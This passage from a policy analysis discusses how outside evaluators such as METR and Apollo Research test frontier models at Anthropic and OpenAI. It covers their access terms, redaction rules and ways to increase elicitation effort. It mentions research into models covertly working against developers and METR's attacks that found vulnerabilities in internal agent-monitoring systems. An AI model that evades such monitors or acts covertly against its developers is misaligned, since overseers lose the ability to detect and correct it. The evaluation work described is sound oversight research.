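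METR disagreed with the company despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public risk report understated how much the company's progress was speeding up. METR could reach this view because it had also seen a private version of the report and other internal data. A longer test of the finished model might never have revealed the understatement.

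### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 set narrower tasks. According to the companies' announcements, quoted by thezvi, Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

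METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour, which goes against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it and OpenAI plan about eight more weeks in early 2027. Goodfire's work on model internals is mainly to benefit OpenAI's own staff.

| Developer and evaluator | Reported team and duration | Subject | Reported publication terms |
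|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Six people; duration not reported | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can criticise |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | Not reported | Chemical and biological section of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, Faculty | Not reported | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Covert behaviour and whether safeguards detect it | Two reports, with possible redactions |
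| OpenAI, METR | Not reported | Misaligned behaviour in one training run | Not reported |
| OpenAI, Transluce | About six weeks, perhaps eight more in 2027 | Quality of alignment tests | No public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Not reported | Model internals during training | Will publish lessons; main audience is OpenAI |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its report. The rule on interviews could be more restrictive, because Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For instance, if an employee mentioned that a safety test was cut short, but no document recorded this and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo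 could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to embed evaluators with employee-level access, and critics say these agreements fall short. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes they have no access to the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain people. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also consider the agreements a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

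METR proposed a wide survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is smaller. OpenAI calls this agreement a first phase, so later ones may be broader.

### Whether embedded evaluators add elicitation effort

Embedded evaluators provide more skilled labour than a typical pre-release test allows. Six people working for four months provide about 520 person-days, compared with 30 for the same team in a one-week window. They can also learn the company's tools once and keep using them.

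But most of that labour is for purposes other than measuring dangerous capabilities. Apollo has to divide its time between four claims about deception and detection, and much of the work will be reading records. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes a similar criticism of METR's six-person team at Anthropic. He argues that the team will spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents if it also has to design its own tests. He fairly compares it with the resident examiners at large banks, who have bigger teams and decades of established practice. Six people can still do good work if they choose a narrow question.

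Two smaller projects support this. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results from OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, also worked for three weeks. Both projects tested safeguards, so they provide little evidence of how much embedded staff would add to tests of a model's hacking or biology skills.

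OpenAI's agreement with METR mentions "elicitation experiments", but these aim to bring out misaligned behaviour in one training run. They could incidentally reveal a dangerous skill, but they wouldn't provide a systematic estimate of how well the model can attack a network. Faculty's planned work for Anthropic seems closer to ordinary capability testing, although Anthropic said in September that it was still working out the details of access and reporting.

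None of the published terms mentions fine-tuning by the evaluator. OpenAI promised Apollo and Transluce "tools and compute" without specifying how many tokens or processor hours they would get, or who decides what a test needs. METR's team at Anthropic may be able to use the same tools as the company's risk assessors, which could allow a lot of elicitation if those tools include training.

The new arrangements therefore add much information, some labour and possibly computation. They will probably have little effect on the overload margin for dangerous capabilities unless the evaluators spend part of their time on elicitation. The arrangements could still improve the margin indirectly, because an embedded team can read the developer's failed test runs, spot a broken tool or a poor scaffold, and ask the developer to repeat the test properly.

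METR did something like this from outside when it reviewed OpenAI's methods for the worst-case tests of gpt-oss and made recommendations. A later summary describes OpenAI's follow-up. With this approach, a few days of an expert's time can improve a test that uses the developer's own hardware, training system and staff. The outsider depends on the developer to do the work honestly, but the test can be much stronger than any the outsider could run alone.

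### Cheaper ways to give testers more

Some useful changes need neither an office nor a long contract. The table compares what each would add.

| Change | What the tester gains | Main cost or risk | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | More precise results from fewer requests | May reveal details of the model's design | Long tasks and weak scaffolds |
| Higher rate limits | More attempts and larger token budgets | Computing capacity | Too few staff to read the results |
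| Standing access between releases | Time to prepare and practise | Security of unreleased models | Capabilities new to the final version |
| Continued testing after release | A longer total test | The public already has the model | The original decision to release |
| Published effort logs | No extra effort, but a clearer result | A little staff time | The limits themselves |

Log-probabilities help most when the answer is short. If a model chooses the right option in a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, a tester needs 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05², or 84 sampled answers, to estimate that figure with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the model answers immediately, the tester can get the figure from the log-probabilities in a single request. Log-probabilities can save even more requests when an answer is rare. A tester needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing an answer that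 the model gives once in 10,000 attempts, but a tester who already knows the answer's exact wording can calculate its probability in one request.

The method is much less useful when a model reasons at length before answering, because the probability of the final answer depends on that reasoning, so the tester still has to sample many chains of thought. It is also limited for tasks such as attacking a network, because no one can list every successful approach in advance. A developer worried about its secrets could return the probabilities of only the listed answers, which would probably reveal less about the model than a full set of scores.

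Raising the rate limit is simpler and should help with more kinds of tests, especially long cyber tasks. But the developer must then set aside computing capacity that its own researchers or customers could have used, so a promise of a specific number of tokens is worth more than a promise of adequate computation.

Standing access would do more for testers' skill and preparation. If a developer releases four major models a year and gives a tester five days with each, the tester gets 20 working days a year with that company's unreleased models. With standing access, the tester could practise on internal versions between launches and start each test with working software and recent experience of similar models. In the illustrative five-day test, where connecting the scaffold took one day and repairs took another, the day saved on connecting could go to repairs, doubling the time for them.

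A version of this already exists. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than timed to public releases, so it could catch dangerous capabilities while only the company's staff were using a model. The participants still had to approve any non-public information in the report, and a periodic assessment might miss a model that appears and is released between rounds.

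Testing can also continue after the launch, when there is less pressure to finish. A tester who had five days with a helpful-only model could keep it for another 15 and publish a fuller result a few weeks later. The tester would still have deeper access than the public product offers. If the developer releases downloadable weights, it can't recall them, so the extra 15 days should come before the release.

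More money could let testers put more labour into all of these tests. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations, although they supply access and tokens. Anthropic, by contrast, is paying Accenture, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. A shared fund could pay testers to keep staff and equipment ready between releases without making them depend on one developer. Training people in the right skills would still take time.

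Publishing effort logs would be the easiest change. A log could state the number of people and working days, the tokens and attempts used, the checkpoint and safeguards, whether the tester could fine-tune the model, and what the tester asked for but didn't get. An entry might read: "Two people for six days, 1.5 billion tokens, helpful-only version, no fine-tuning, scores still rising at the token limit." From this, readers would know to treat the result as a lower bound.

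Apollo has said that its OpenAI reports will include the questions it couldn't assess, and METR has said that its Anthropic report will describe the limits on its work. Developers could publish the same kind of information about their own tests. Little of it would help a competitor build a better model, so the usual argument for secrecy is much weaker here than for training data or architecture.
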